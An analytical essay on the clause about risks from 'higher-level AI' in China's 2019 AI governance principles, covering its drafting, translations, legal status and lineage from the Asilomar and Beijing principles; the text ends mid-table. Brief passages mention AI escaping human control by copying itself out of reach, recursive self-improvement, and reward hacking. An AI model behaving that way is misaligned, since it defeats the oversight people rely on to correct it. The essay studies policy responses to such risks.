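# The clause on risks from higher-level AI in China's 2019 AI governance principles

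## The 2019 principles and the committee that wrote them

The *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* are eight principles for developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). China's National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, a group of seven experts working under the Ministry of Science and Technology, published them on 17 June 2019. Most of the text concerns problems that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and careless handling of personal data. The last sentence of the eighth principle, in the English version carried by the state newspaper China Daily, calls for continuing research and foresight on the "potential risks of higher level of AI in the future".

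The clause is only one sentence, so it would be easy to read too much into it. It deserves study because it is an early case of people close to a national government asking for work on the dangers of AI that did not yet exist. This was not an obvious request to make in China in 2019. In March of that year, Li Yanhong, chief executive of the search company Baidu, told people not to worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, saying the technology had not got that far and never would. *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (Zhang, 2019) reports the remark alongside Li's proposals to a national advisory body. One of these was about AI ethics, so a person could take that subject seriously and still dismiss this particular worry.

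Three terms recur in debates about more advanced AI, and the committee used none of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at a human level, unlike a face-recognition system, which does only one kind of task. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. People might keep control of even a very capable system, and they could in principle lose control of one well short of superintelligence, for instance if it had copied itself to computers they could not reach.

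The committee used the term "controllability" (可控) in the preamble and in the fifth principle. The term is common in Chinese policy and can mean anything from technical reliability to human or state control, so its use here is weak evidence that the drafters had loss of control in mind.

### The 2017 plan and the office behind the committee

The committee grew out of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English in *Full Translation* less than two weeks later. Most of the plan is industrial strategy. The State Council wanted China to be the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also set a timetable for rules, with ethical norms in some areas by 2020, initial laws and a capacity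 to assess AI safety by 2025, and a more complete legal and ethical system by 2030.

The State Council gave the job of carrying this out to a new office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. Translators call the office the Implementation Office or the Promotion Office. Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pieced together its early history from official notices. His *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* says the office dates from a kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017 and brings together representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. At the same meeting, the ministry announced a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people, most of them academics. This committee is separate from the 2019 governance committee, but Xue Lan, who later chaired the governance committee,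 belonged to both.

Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers. That year he called for the "healthy development" of AI through laws, ethics, institutions and regulation, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German research institute on China.

The office then created the governance committee. In the announcement that accompanied the Chinese text, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the committee said the office had set it up to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social questions that AI raises, and to promote global governance of AI. Many accounts, including the survey article *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, credit the ministry directly, which is a minor simplification because the office is part of the ministry.

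Sources disagree about the month the committee was founded. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), written for the state broadcaster CGTN, describes the committee as new in February 2019. *Translation* (2019), from New America, the Washington think tank that published an English text on the day of release, puts the founding in March and cites Xue Lan, who as chairman should know. But Murphy notes that the office held its annual work conference on 15 February 2019, which would have been a natural occasion to announce a new committee, although he mentions no such announcement. The two dates could both be right if the office created the committee in February and the members started work in March. February is the more likely founding date, but some doubt remains.

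### Long-term risk in the 2017 plan

The governance committee did not simply copy its concern about higher-level AI from the plan. In the plan's overview of the dangers, the State Council listed changes in employment, strain on legal and social theories, violations of privacy, and challenges to international relations and norms. It called for forward-looking prevention so that AI would develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way. In the part on safety supervision, it made employment the near-term focus and AI's effect on "social ethics" the long-term focus. That long-term focus covered the morals and relations of a society, and the State Council did not mention machines surpassing the people who made them.

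In the part of its 2017 AI plan on major science projects, the State Council asked for continuing prediction and research on the development of AI and for study of its economic and social effects. Official forecasting of AI was therefore an established idea by 2019. The committee applied it to the risks from more advanced systems, rather than to the course of the technology and its economic effects.

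In the second passage, a sentence on international cooperation, the State Council named "robot alienation" alongside safety supervision as a problem that countries should study jointly. Alienation (异化) is, among other things, a Marxist term for something people have made that turns into a power over them, so the phrase may well refer to robots no longer serving human purposes. The State Council did not explain it there. The phrase is a suggestive but slight precedent for the higher-level AI clause, since it is only two words in a very long document.

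### Members and drafting

New America lists the seven members and their institutions:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an e-commerce company
- Yin Qi, Megvii, a face-recognition company

No ministry appears among these affiliations. Xue Lan is a public policy scholar whose fields include crisis management, global governance and innovation policy, according to his profile at Tsinghua, Schwarzman College's *薛 澜*. MERICS took the two executives' membership as a sign that companies in China help write policy guidance directly. In the same report, MERICS said that companies that make pledges on AI ethics often also sell face recognition and similar tools to the security services.

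The committee drafted the principles quickly, in about four months if it dates from February. It called them its priority for the year, and in May the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that work on them was under way. In its Chinese announcement, the committee mentions an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts, and consultation with a range of parties, and claims a broad consensus for the result. Zhang's China Daily article, *New principles in place for future AI growth* (2019), gives much the same account, but its wording is so close to the announcement's that it is hardly independent confirmation. The only named outside contributor is Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, who reportedly sent written recommendations for the committee's first meeting.

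In its announcement, the committee did not say how many suggestions it received, whom it consulted, or what changed between drafts. The final wording probably got past a fair number of readers who could have objected to anything they found odd. The committee also did not say who proposed the last sentence or when it was added. One possible influence was the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released on 28 May, less than three weeks earlier.

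### The eight principles

The committee addressed the principles to everyone involved in developing AI. In brief:

1. Harmony and human-friendliness: develop AI for the well-being of humanity, in keeping with human values, and prevent its misuse.
2. Fairness and justice: protect the interests of those affected, and remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusion and sharing: use AI for green and balanced development, help vulnerable groups adapt, and avoid monopolies over data and platforms.
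4. Respect for privacy: set limits on the collection and use of personal information, and let people withdraw their permission.
5. Safety and controllability: make AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and build the capacity to assess their safety.
6. Shared responsibility: make clear who answers for what among developers, users and beneficiaries, and tell people about possible risks.
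7. Open collaboration: cooperate across disciplines and borders, and work towards an international governance framework that respects each country's own principles.
8. Agile governance: adjust rules and institutions as the technology develops, deal with risks promptly, and keep studying the risks of higher-level AI.

The English translations are not always exact. In the first principle, both the China Daily version and New America's have "human rights", but the Chinese phrase, 人类权益, means the rights and interests of humankind and is not the usual term for human rights (人权). In any case, MERICS warned that the reference does not imply endorsement of liberal democratic values. The China Daily version also mentions the United Nations sustainable development goals in the preamble, where the Chinese mentions only sustainable development in the economy, society and ecology.

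The sentence about higher-level AI seems to have attracted little notice on the day of release. In the remarks that Liu quoted, Xue Lan defended the government's record on regulation, Zeng Yi talked about harmony between humans and ecology and about local pilot zones, and Li Renhan explained why Chinese AI was growing so fast. China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, which relays the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xue's remarks on balancing development with governance and Zeng's on international cooperation. Nobody presented the clause as the headline, though these are short news items and the members may have said more.

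### Legal status

The Governance Principles are not legally binding. The committee wrote what parties "should" do and set no penalties, deadlines or enforcement body. Even its strictest provisions depend on other rules. Under shared responsibility, for example, it told developers and users to obey laws and regulations strictly, which they already had to do, and called for an accountability mechanism without creating one.

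Press coverage sometimes overstated the authority of the principles and the committee. China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) used the word "regulate" in its headline, but the article correctly described "guiding principles" that experts expected to serve as an "instructive framework" for scientists and lawmakers. CGTN called the committee the government's "AI branch", which exaggerates its role, since the ministry wanted policy recommendations and ideas for international cooperation from it. More than a year after the committee was founded, Xue Lan was still speaking as an adviser on rules made by others when he told a Shanghai conference that regulations on the ownership and use of data needed improvement, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China's AI leadership ambitions*.

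Specialists have described the document's status differently. AGORA, Georgetown's database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted by the Chinese central government (AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019)). This gets the state connection right, since a body under a central ministry issued the text, but "enacted" wrongly suggests a statute or regulation. The summary in the same entry calls the principles "aspirational", which is much more accurate. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, gave its *Translation* (2019) the headline "Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles'". That is accurate about authorship, since only the committee signed the document, but the headline alone could make a reader think it was an open letter from scholars.

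MERICS called the principles "the most official formulation" of China's approach to AI ethics up to 2021, and named the ministry as issuer and the expert group as drafter. Two other texts from that spring had less official origins. The Beijing AI Principles came from a research institute, and a pledge on self-discipline came from an industry alliance. The ministry's principles were more official than either, but this did not make them law, and MERICS did not suggest that it did.

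The ministry's conduct supports the MERICS reading. On 31 October 2019 Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, opened a conference in Beijing by listing what his ministry had done to carry out the 2017 plan. He included the creation of the committee and the release of the principles, which he said showed China's basic attitude towards developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). He would be unlikely to list the principles among the ministry's work if it regarded them as the private opinion of seven experts. In the reported passage, however, he referred to the document as a whole and did not single out the sentence on higher-level AI.

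## What the sentence says, part by part

The higher-level AI clause is 44 characters long in Chinese. Translated fairly literally, it calls for continuing research and advance judgement on the potential risks of future, more advanced AI, and for ensuring that AI always develops in a direction good for humankind.

English readers have mostly met the clause in one of two versions. China Daily published one under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The DigiChina project produced the other, which New America published. Other English copies come from these two. Zeng Yi's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted the China Daily text, and AGORA reuses DigiChina's, so several copies with the same wording may be a single translation.

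| Chinese | Literal sense | China Daily | New America |
|---|---|---|---|
| 未来更高级人工智能 | future, more advanced AI | "higher level of AI in the future" | "increasingly advanced AI" |
| 潜在风险 | potential risks | "potential risks" | "potential future risks" |
| 持续开展 | carry out on a continuing basis | "continuous … are required" | "continue to" |
| 研究和预判 | research and advance judgement | "research and foresight" | "research and anticipate" |
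| 确保 | ensure | "to ensure" | "and ensure" |
| 有利于人类的方向 | a direction good for humankind | "beneficial for human society" | "a direction that is beneficial to society" |

### A step or a slope

The hardest part to translate is 更高级. The word 高级 means "advanced" or "high-grade", and it is often the top level in Chinese courses and job titles, above elementary (初级) and intermediate (中级). Adding 更 ("more") makes it comparative. The committee did not say what the future AI would be more advanced than, though the AI of 2019 is the obvious answer.

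"Higher level of AI" suggests that AI comes in distinct levels and that the risks in question belong to a level nobody has reached. "Increasingly advanced AI" suggests gradual change, in which systems get somewhat more capable each year and no line separates one kind from the next.

If "higher-level AI" means a distinct stage of AI, researchers need to work out what that stage is and how they would recognise it. If it means AI that gradually becomes more advanced, they can start with next year's products, and a company that checked each new model for new problems could fairly claim to be doing what the committee wanted.

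The Chinese allows both readings, but "increasingly" in DigiChina's translation adds the idea of a continuing trend. Chinese has everyday words for this, such as 日益 and 越来越, and the committee used neither. The translators also moved "future" so that it describes the risks, whereas 未来 ("future") comes directly before the AI in the Chinese. Unlike "future, more advanced AI", "increasingly advanced AI" could include systems already on sale in 2019.

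The China Daily version is therefore closer on this phrase, although "higher level of AI" is not idiomatic English. The wording also makes it easy for a reader who already has AGI in mind to think the sentence refers to AGI. "More advanced AI" would have been a better translation than either.

### A duty or an exhortation

China Daily's "are required" makes the sentence look like a duty, but nothing in the Chinese corresponds to those words. The committee normally used 应 ("should") for obligations. In the Chinese text, signed 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, that word occurs in the preamble and in each of the first six principles, but not in the seventh or eighth. The sentences in those two open with verbs such as "encourage" and "respect", as Chinese policy sentences often do. In the preamble, however, the committee told everyone involved in AI development that they should follow all eight principles,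 so "should" still applies to the clause indirectly.

The English may not have been meant to impose a duty either. Saying that research is required to ensure that AI stays beneficial could just mean that keeping it beneficial takes research.

The translations also differ in how they treat the comma in the middle of the sentence. In the China Daily version, the purpose of the research is to ensure that AI is beneficial. DigiChina's translators joined the halves with "and", which produces two instructions, to study the risks and to ensure that AI moves in a beneficial direction. The second would be a far bigger undertaking than any research programme.

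The Chinese text links 确保 ("ensure") to the rest of the sentence with only a comma, so the grammar allows it to introduce either another task or the purpose of the earlier ones. The purpose reading is more likely because the committee used the same verb in a list of purposes in the preamble, and policy drafters often end a sentence this way to state its purpose. On that reading, the committee asked only for research and anticipation.

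"Foresight" is a slightly grand translation of 预判. In English-language policy circles, "foresight" can refer to a professional field with its own methods, while 预判 is an ordinary word for making a judgement before the event, as a goalkeeper does when guessing which way a penalty will go. DigiChina's "anticipate" is closer in tone. Either way, the committee wanted people to commit to a view of what might go wrong, not just collect information.

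### Humankind or society

The last few words differ between sources, which may not all go back to the same Chinese text. A copy of the principles hosted by Sun Yat-sen University and signed by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 ends with AI developing in a direction good for 人类 (humankind). DigiChina's translation has "society", which would normally be 社会. China Daily's "human society" looks like a translation of 人类社会, which combines the two.

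DigiChina's wording is some evidence that a second Chinese version existed. Elsewhere in the document, its translators rendered 人类 as "humanity" or "human" wherever it mattered, including in the first principle, on the common well-being of humanity. They had no obvious reason to switch to "society" at the end. Their version of the eighth principle also lacks the word "promptly" (及时), which is in the university copy where the committee asks people to find and resolve risks. The word could be missing because they worked from a different source text, but it could equally be a slip, since they published the translation on the day the principles came out.

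The China Daily version is much weaker evidence because its English follows the Chinese so loosely. The eighth principle alone includes a call for "high vigilance" and a statement that governance should be "adaptive and inclusive", neither of which is in the Chinese copy. Someone who added whole phrases could easily have changed "humankind" to "human society" for style.

Two Chinese versions may have circulated, but the second is only inferred from English translations. The only direct evidence is for the ending with 人类, and it comes from a reproduction on numbered pages of a longer document, so it doesn't establish what the ministry first put online. Resolving the question would require the ministry's original posting.

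Not much depends on whether the sentence ends with "humankind" or "society". "Humankind" fits more easily with worries about what AI might do to the species as a whole, while "society" could mean one country's social order. But the committee had already made the common well-being of humanity the goal of AI development in the first principle, so the document would still cover humankind if this sentence ended with "society". Nor does ending with "humankind" show that the drafters were thinking about extinction, since people also say that vaccines and good roads benefit humankind.

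### The five elements

A reader can look for the same five elements in any text about advanced AI: which AI it covers, what action it calls for, who must act, how severe the harm might be, and what the goal is. The committee left much of this open in its sentence.

The term "higher-level AI" is vague, because the committee gave no capability that would qualify a system, such as matching human beings across most tasks or acting without supervision. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), by contrast, names AGI and superintelligence. A committee member who thought AGI was a fantasy could still sign the vaguer wording, and it will not go out of date, because there will always be some more advanced AI to come. However, it also leaves no way to tell when higher-level AI has arrived.

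The sentence calls for research and advance judgement. Both produce knowledge, but the committee did not say what should be done with it, for instance whether researchers should publish their findings or report them to a ministry.

The clause does not assign research on higher-level AI to anyone in particular. The Chinese sentence has no subject, and the only candidates are the "parties involved in AI development" from the preamble, a group so broad that each member can leave the work to the others. The seventh principle, on open collaboration, is more specific, listing international organisations, government departments, research institutions, schools, companies, social organisations and the public. The clause on higher-level AI could have named at least the research institutions but does not.

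The committee did not say how severe the risks might be. "Potential risks" could mean lost jobs or a catastrophe, and the phrase has no adjective such as "major" or "irreversible". The committee did use urgent language for AI in general in the fifth principle, where it asked people to pay close attention (高度关注) to the safety of AI systems. The only hints of higher stakes in the last sentence are "ensure" and "always", which are strong words to use if failure would not matter much.

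The aim is to benefit humankind, which is broader than keeping control of AI or avoiding disaster, though it presumably includes both. The committee also took continued development for granted, since it wrote about the direction of AI's development and never raised the possibility that AI should not develop further.

Several things that would give a clause like this some practical force are missing:

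- a trigger, such as a test result that would oblige developers to do something
- a budget for the research
- a deadline for a first assessment
- any power to delay or stop the development of a system that looked dangerous.

The whole document is non-binding and a budget would be out of place in a statement of principles, so it would be unfair to fault this clause much for lacking either binding force or funding. But it is also less specific than the clauses around it. The committee asked for specific mechanisms on privacy, safety assessment and accountability, and the first principle explicitly says that people should prohibit the abuse and malicious use of AI. For higher-level AI, the committee proposed neither a mechanism nor a prohibition. An official could satisfy the clause by commissioning an occasional paper, or cite it in support of a large research programme, since it sets no upper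 limit.

### Why the clause comes under agile governance

The committee put the sentence at the end of the eighth principle, on agile governance, though it seems to fit better under the fifth, on safety and controllability. If the committee chose this placement deliberately, that affects what kind of request it was making.

The eighth principle has three sentences. In the first, the committee asked people to respect the regularities of AI development (发展规律), and to find and resolve risks promptly while promoting innovation and orderly growth. In the second, it asked for better technical tools, management and governance systems, and for the principles to apply throughout the life of AI products and services. The third is the clause on higher-level AI. In context, it seems to be the long-term part of a single task, in which people deal with the risks of today's AI as they come up and study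 the risks of future AI so that the rules can change in time.

On that reading, an adaptive policy succeeds if regulators are not taken by surprise. Researchers report their findings to regulators, who update the rules while development continues. Nobody has to show that a more advanced system is safe before building it. The opening words about respecting how AI develops support this reading, since they sound like advice not to obstruct the technology.

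The committee did not link higher-level AI to the controllability of the systems themselves. One would expect such a link if it had meant the clause as a safety demand. It might have said that developers should not deploy higher-level AI until they could control it, or that the capacity to assess safety, which it wanted under the fifth principle, should also cover future systems. The preamble does include "safe, reliable and controllable" AI among its purposes, which apply to everything that follows, so a reader can infer the link without distorting the text.

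The clause may also have been kept out of the fifth principle because that principle mostly lists properties that AI systems should have, such as being easy to audit. An instruction to study systems that do not exist would have fitted awkwardly there. The clause may come last partly for effect, since this lets the document end, as it began, on the good of humankind.

At least one committee member was interested in agile governance beyond its use as a heading. Xue Lan lectured on the idea in Shanghai on 18 October 2019, four months after the launch, according to Tongji University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Agile Governance* (2021). The committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) also kept the heading in its 2021 Ethical Norms and used it to ask for steady improvement in governance and a realistic view of AI's potential and limits.

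The adaptive reading fits the text better, although "always" is hard to reconcile with it. Adjusting rules along the way means accepting some mistakes and correcting them later, which works only if the mistakes are correctable. Someone who wants to ensure that AI is always beneficial cannot rely on fixing things afterwards. If the committee meant "always" seriously, at least some of the research would have to be about harms that no later rule could undo. More probably, the word is conventional wording for the end of an official document, but the text alone cannot rule out the stricter meaning.

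### What the members said about it

The members' remarks at the launch were mostly about AI that already existed. Xue Lan told China Daily that the technology was changing economic structures, governance, national security and international relations. The problems he listed were data privacy, machine ethics, AI safety and risks, and misuse such as deepfakes (videos manipulated with AI). "AI safety and risks" could include future systems, but in Zhang's report the only example he explained was the deepfake.

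Li Renhan came closest to addressing loss of control, but he played it down, saying that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". He wanted regulators to steer AI in the right direction and leave room for exploration and growth, which is roughly what agile governance means.

Zeng Yi's remarks suggest the opposite. He told the same newspaper that many AI scientists and engineers had no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of their work. In a television report by Liu (2019) for CGTN, he said, "We need to have strategic research to predict the future". The clause also pairs research with prediction, and no other member's reported remarks come as close to it. But he was talking about where things were heading and did not mention risks or more advanced AI. In the broadcast, he then moves straight on to pilot zones in Beijing and Shanghai, so an editor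 may have cut something he said in between.

All this gives some support to the modest reading that the committee wanted people to pay attention to the future and was not sounding an alarm. The support is limited, since reporters choose their questions and quotations, and deepfakes were in the news because the United States Congress had held its first hearing on them the week before.

Li's remark is better evidence than what the others left unsaid, because he was a member of the committee and was discouraging the idea of uncontrollable AI on the day of the launch. But he was talking about AI as it was in 2019, and someone can consistently think that present systems are manageable and that future ones need study. Li and Zeng may also have supported the same sentence for different reasons, since its vagueness would have made that easy.

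Huang Tiejun, another member, had more room to explain the principles in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, a survey he wrote with Wenjun Wu and Ke Gong for the journal Engineering in 2020. They gave the Governance Principles one sentence, citing China Daily's English version, and did not mention the higher-level AI clause. In the next sentence they described the Beijing AI Principles as covering research, development, use, governance and "long-term planning", so if they associated either document with the long term, it was the Beijing one.

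The paper then sets out five common principles, none of which is about future AI: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. They come from a 2018 study, with Zeng Yi as first author, of more than 20 earlier proposals. They predate the Governance Principles, so they are not a summary of the committee's eight.

Despite the omission, Huang and his co-authors were familiar with the subject. They cited a survey of AGI safety research, including work on systems that learn human moral preferences from experience. They also described reward hacking, in which a system trained with rewards finds a loophole and collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted. They treated these as open technical problems and did not connect them to the committee's request for research on potential risks.

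The article closes by recommending international agreement on principles, joint work on governance technology, open engineering platforms, clearly defined ethical test cases, and education in ethics. Any of these might help with more advanced AI, but none is a proposal to study its risks. About six months after the launch, one of the members summarised the principles for international readers and left the clause out. This makes it harder to argue that the members saw the clause as central to their document. It does not prove that Huang thought the clause unimportant, because the article is mainly a survey of techniques for existing systems.

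## From Asilomar and Beijing to the June 2019 wording

About three weeks before the governance committee published its principles, another group in Beijing released a set containing a sentence very similar to the higher-level AI clause. The main difference was that it named AGI and superintelligence. Zeng Yi led the drafting of the Beijing document and also sat on the governance committee. He had earlier studied the Asilomar AI Principles, which came from a 2017 conference in California. The Asilomar AI Principles openly discuss catastrophic and existential risk. The higher-level AI clause plausibly derives from them through the Beijing document, with milder wording at each step.

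### The Asilomar principles on advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale disasters. Before the meeting, its staff reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on managing the technology, and tried to distil the list into principles, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The ideas may therefore predate the conference.

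The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 entries, which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed. Most concern research practice and ethics. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", are about advanced AI:

- Capability caution (19): since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do.
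- Importance (20): advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with care and resources to match.
- Risks (21): people must plan for and mitigate the risks of AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, in proportion to their expected impact.
- Recursive self-improvement (22): strict safety and control measures must apply to AI that improves or copies itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity.
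- Common good (23): people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

Capability caution is a rule about what to believe. The other four depend on it, because someone who was sure that AI would never get much beyond its present level would have no reason to plan for anything more. In March 2019, Li Yanhong of Baidu said that AI would never surpass humans, which is the kind of assumption the signatories wanted people to avoid.

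Of the five principles, only the one on recursive self-improvement demands controls on a particular kind of system. The worry is that an AI system could build a slightly better version of itself, which could then build the next, and so on, until the abilities of these systems grew faster than people could check them. The signatories used "must" in this principle and the risks principle, and "should" in the other three.

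The Asilomar AI Principles were less definite about who should do this work. Of the five principles on longer-term issues, the one on capability caution says "we" and the other four name nobody. It was therefore not unusual for this kind of document that the governance committee did not assign the research to anyone.

### Matching effort to expected impact

Under the risks principle, a risk deserves planning and mitigation in proportion to its expected impact. Expected impact is usually calculated by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would cause.

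An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a government faces two risks over the next ten years:

- Faulty diagnostic software has a 50% chance of killing 200 people. The expected toll is 0.5 × 200 = 100 deaths.
- A much more advanced AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping control and killing 10 million people. The expected toll is 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths.

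Under the Asilomar rule, the advanced system deserves ten times as much effort as the software. If the government had 11 million yuan to spend on the two, it would spend 10 million on preventing a disaster from the advanced system. An official who looked only at likelihood would ignore that system, since it will almost certainly cause no disaster.

If further study lowered the probability of the catastrophe to 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would fall to one death, and the software would warrant a hundred times as much effort as the advanced system. The rule can therefore favour either risk, depending on a probability that nobody knows well.

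The committee's request for "research and foresight" includes no such rule. In both versions of the example, an occasional paper would satisfy the request, even if the paper put the expected toll at 1,000 deaths and nobody acted. The request is still useful, because the research could supply the probability estimate that a proportional rule requires. But the committee did not say how much more people should do if that estimate were alarming.

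Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about the Asilomar rule. Roman Yampolskiy and Bart Selman, both computer scientists, defended the reasoning that even a small chance of an enormous harm deserves serious attention. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, thought "commensurate" was ambiguous, since effort could match the probability, the damage, or the two combined. He also worried that enormous harms would dominate the calculation however small their probability, and gave 0.000001 percent as an example.

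Lin's worry depends on what one counts as harm. His odds of one in 100 million, applied to the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, give 75 expected deaths, fewer than from the faulty software in the example. If one also counts people who would never be born, the total depends on how many one assumes. An invented figure of a trillion future lives gives 10,000 expected deaths at the same odds, and nothing stops someone from choosing a larger figure.

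Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had a more practical objection. He told Conn that attention should be proportional to how much good it would do. If a million yuan would halve the risk from the software, spending it there would save 50 expected lives. If the same money would reduce the risk from the advanced system by only 1%, it would save 10, even though that risk is ten times larger. He is right, and this is a further reason to fund research, because people have to study a risk to learn whether they can reduce it.

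Dan Weld, a computer scientist, endorsed the principle but was uneasy about its focus, because he thought the immediate danger had less to do with a system's intelligence than with what it could do on its own. Knight Capital's automated trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's far more intelligent Go-playing program, had never hurt anyone. Weld's concern also applies to the Chinese clause. If researchers took "higher-level" to mean only "more intelligent", they might study the wrong systems, although the term is loose enough to include more autonomous ones.

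### How well Asilomar was known in China

Zeng Yi knew the Asilomar principles. In December 2018, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* and listed Asilomar first. They searched each set for keywords on ten topics, such as privacy, fairness and safety. One topic was AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they found most sets did not cover.

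They had also read the Asilomar text closely. They cited its caution about AI that improves itself, and pointed out that the text treated transparency in court decisions and transparency about failures separately, two things other groups tended to mix up.

At the end of the paper, Zeng and his co-authors recommended long-term planning on AGI and superintelligence, which they said could allow "arrangements for potential risks in advance". This recommendation already contains much of the later wording. "Long-term Planning" became the title of the Beijing principle, "potential risks" occurs in both 2019 texts, and the governance committee expressed the idea of "in advance" with 预判 (judging beforehand).

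In this study, the authors thanked a research centre of the Ministry of Science and Technology for its support under a project on the social ethics of AI. Zeng had been an invited expert at that centre since 2018, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of his appointments. So before the governance committee existed, a ministry centre was supporting work that recommended planning for superintelligence. This does not mean that officials read the recommendation or agreed with it.

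Zeng could also have become interested in AGI without Asilomar. The 27 sets included the 2018 charter, mostly about AGI, of the American AI developer OpenAI. BrainCog also lists him as a 2018–2021 adviser to a University of Cambridge project on types of AGI and their risks.

Drafters who preferred Chinese could probably have read the principles too. *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles* (2019), a short note dated 9 June, lists Chinese among the available languages. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website has a bilingual copy, *Asilomar AI Principles*, but it is undated and may not be the version that anyone on the committee saw.

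In that copy, "advanced AI" is 高级人工智能. The committee's term is the same phrase with "future" and "more" in front of it. The translator also added "to humankind" in brackets to "beneficial intelligence", and the committee's wording likewise ends with what is good for humankind. These matches are weak evidence of borrowing, because 高级 is an everyday word and official writers probably didn't need the Asilomar conference to give them the idea that AI should be good for people.

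The translator also changed the meaning of some principles. In the risks principle, they replaced effort "commensurate with their expected impact" with targeted planning and efforts to reduce "foreseeable" (可预见) impacts, which removed the proportionality rule. In the English capability principle, the signatories warned against any strong assumptions about the upper limit because there was no consensus. The translator narrowed this to a warning against setting the limit too high, and added that there was no consensus on the warning. A committee member who relied on this translation would not have known there was a proportionality rule to leave out. Zeng would have known, since he cited the English page.

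Chinese legislators had heard of Asilomar as well. In the autumn of 2018 Tan Tieniu, a computer vision professor and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a lecture on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the national legislature between its yearly sessions. He mentioned the 23 principles as an example of how seriously people in developed countries took AI regulation (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He then told the legislators that China was lagging in laws and risk management. He didn't go into the principles on superintelligence or existential risk.

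Tan mostly urged calm about advanced AI. He told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and that current systems had intelligence but no wisdom. He listed several misconceptions that he thought would harm AI's development, including that AI was about to surpass human intelligence completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. But he also called the move from specialised to general AI an "inevitable trend" and noted that DeepMind and Microsoft were working on it.

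Tan also used a scheme from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in which AI develops from rule-based to statistical to autonomous intelligence. He said the world was still mainly in the statistical phase. Listeners who thought of AI in these phases could easily have taken "higher-level AI" to mean the autonomous phase. This slightly supports reading the clause as referring to a distinct stage of AI, but there is no sign that the committee had the scheme in mind.

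### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its principles on 25 May 2019, 23 days before the governance committee published its own. New America and a German journal's reprint of the academy's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) both give the date as 28 May. That can't be the original release date, because the state news agency Xinhua had already covered the launch on 26 May in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

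The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched the Beijing AI Principles jointly with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The 15 principles cover the research, use and governance of AI. The last, "Long-term Planning", calls for encouraging continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Superintelligence". It also calls for considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always be beneficial to society and nature. Augmented intelligence usually means AI that extends people's abilities instead of replacing them.

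| Element | Asilomar AI Principles, nos. 19–23 (2017) | Beijing AI Principles, "Long-term Planning" (May 2019) | Higher-level AI clause (June 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI | Advanced AI, AI that improves or copies itself, superintelligence | Augmented intelligence, AGI, superintelligence | "Higher-level AI", undefined |
| What must be done | Plan and mitigate in proportion to expected impact; apply strict controls to self-improving AI | Encourage continuous research; consider strategic designs | Carry out continuing research and anticipation |
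| Who must act | "We" in one principle, nobody named in the others | Nobody named | Nobody named; all parties in AI development, through the preamble |
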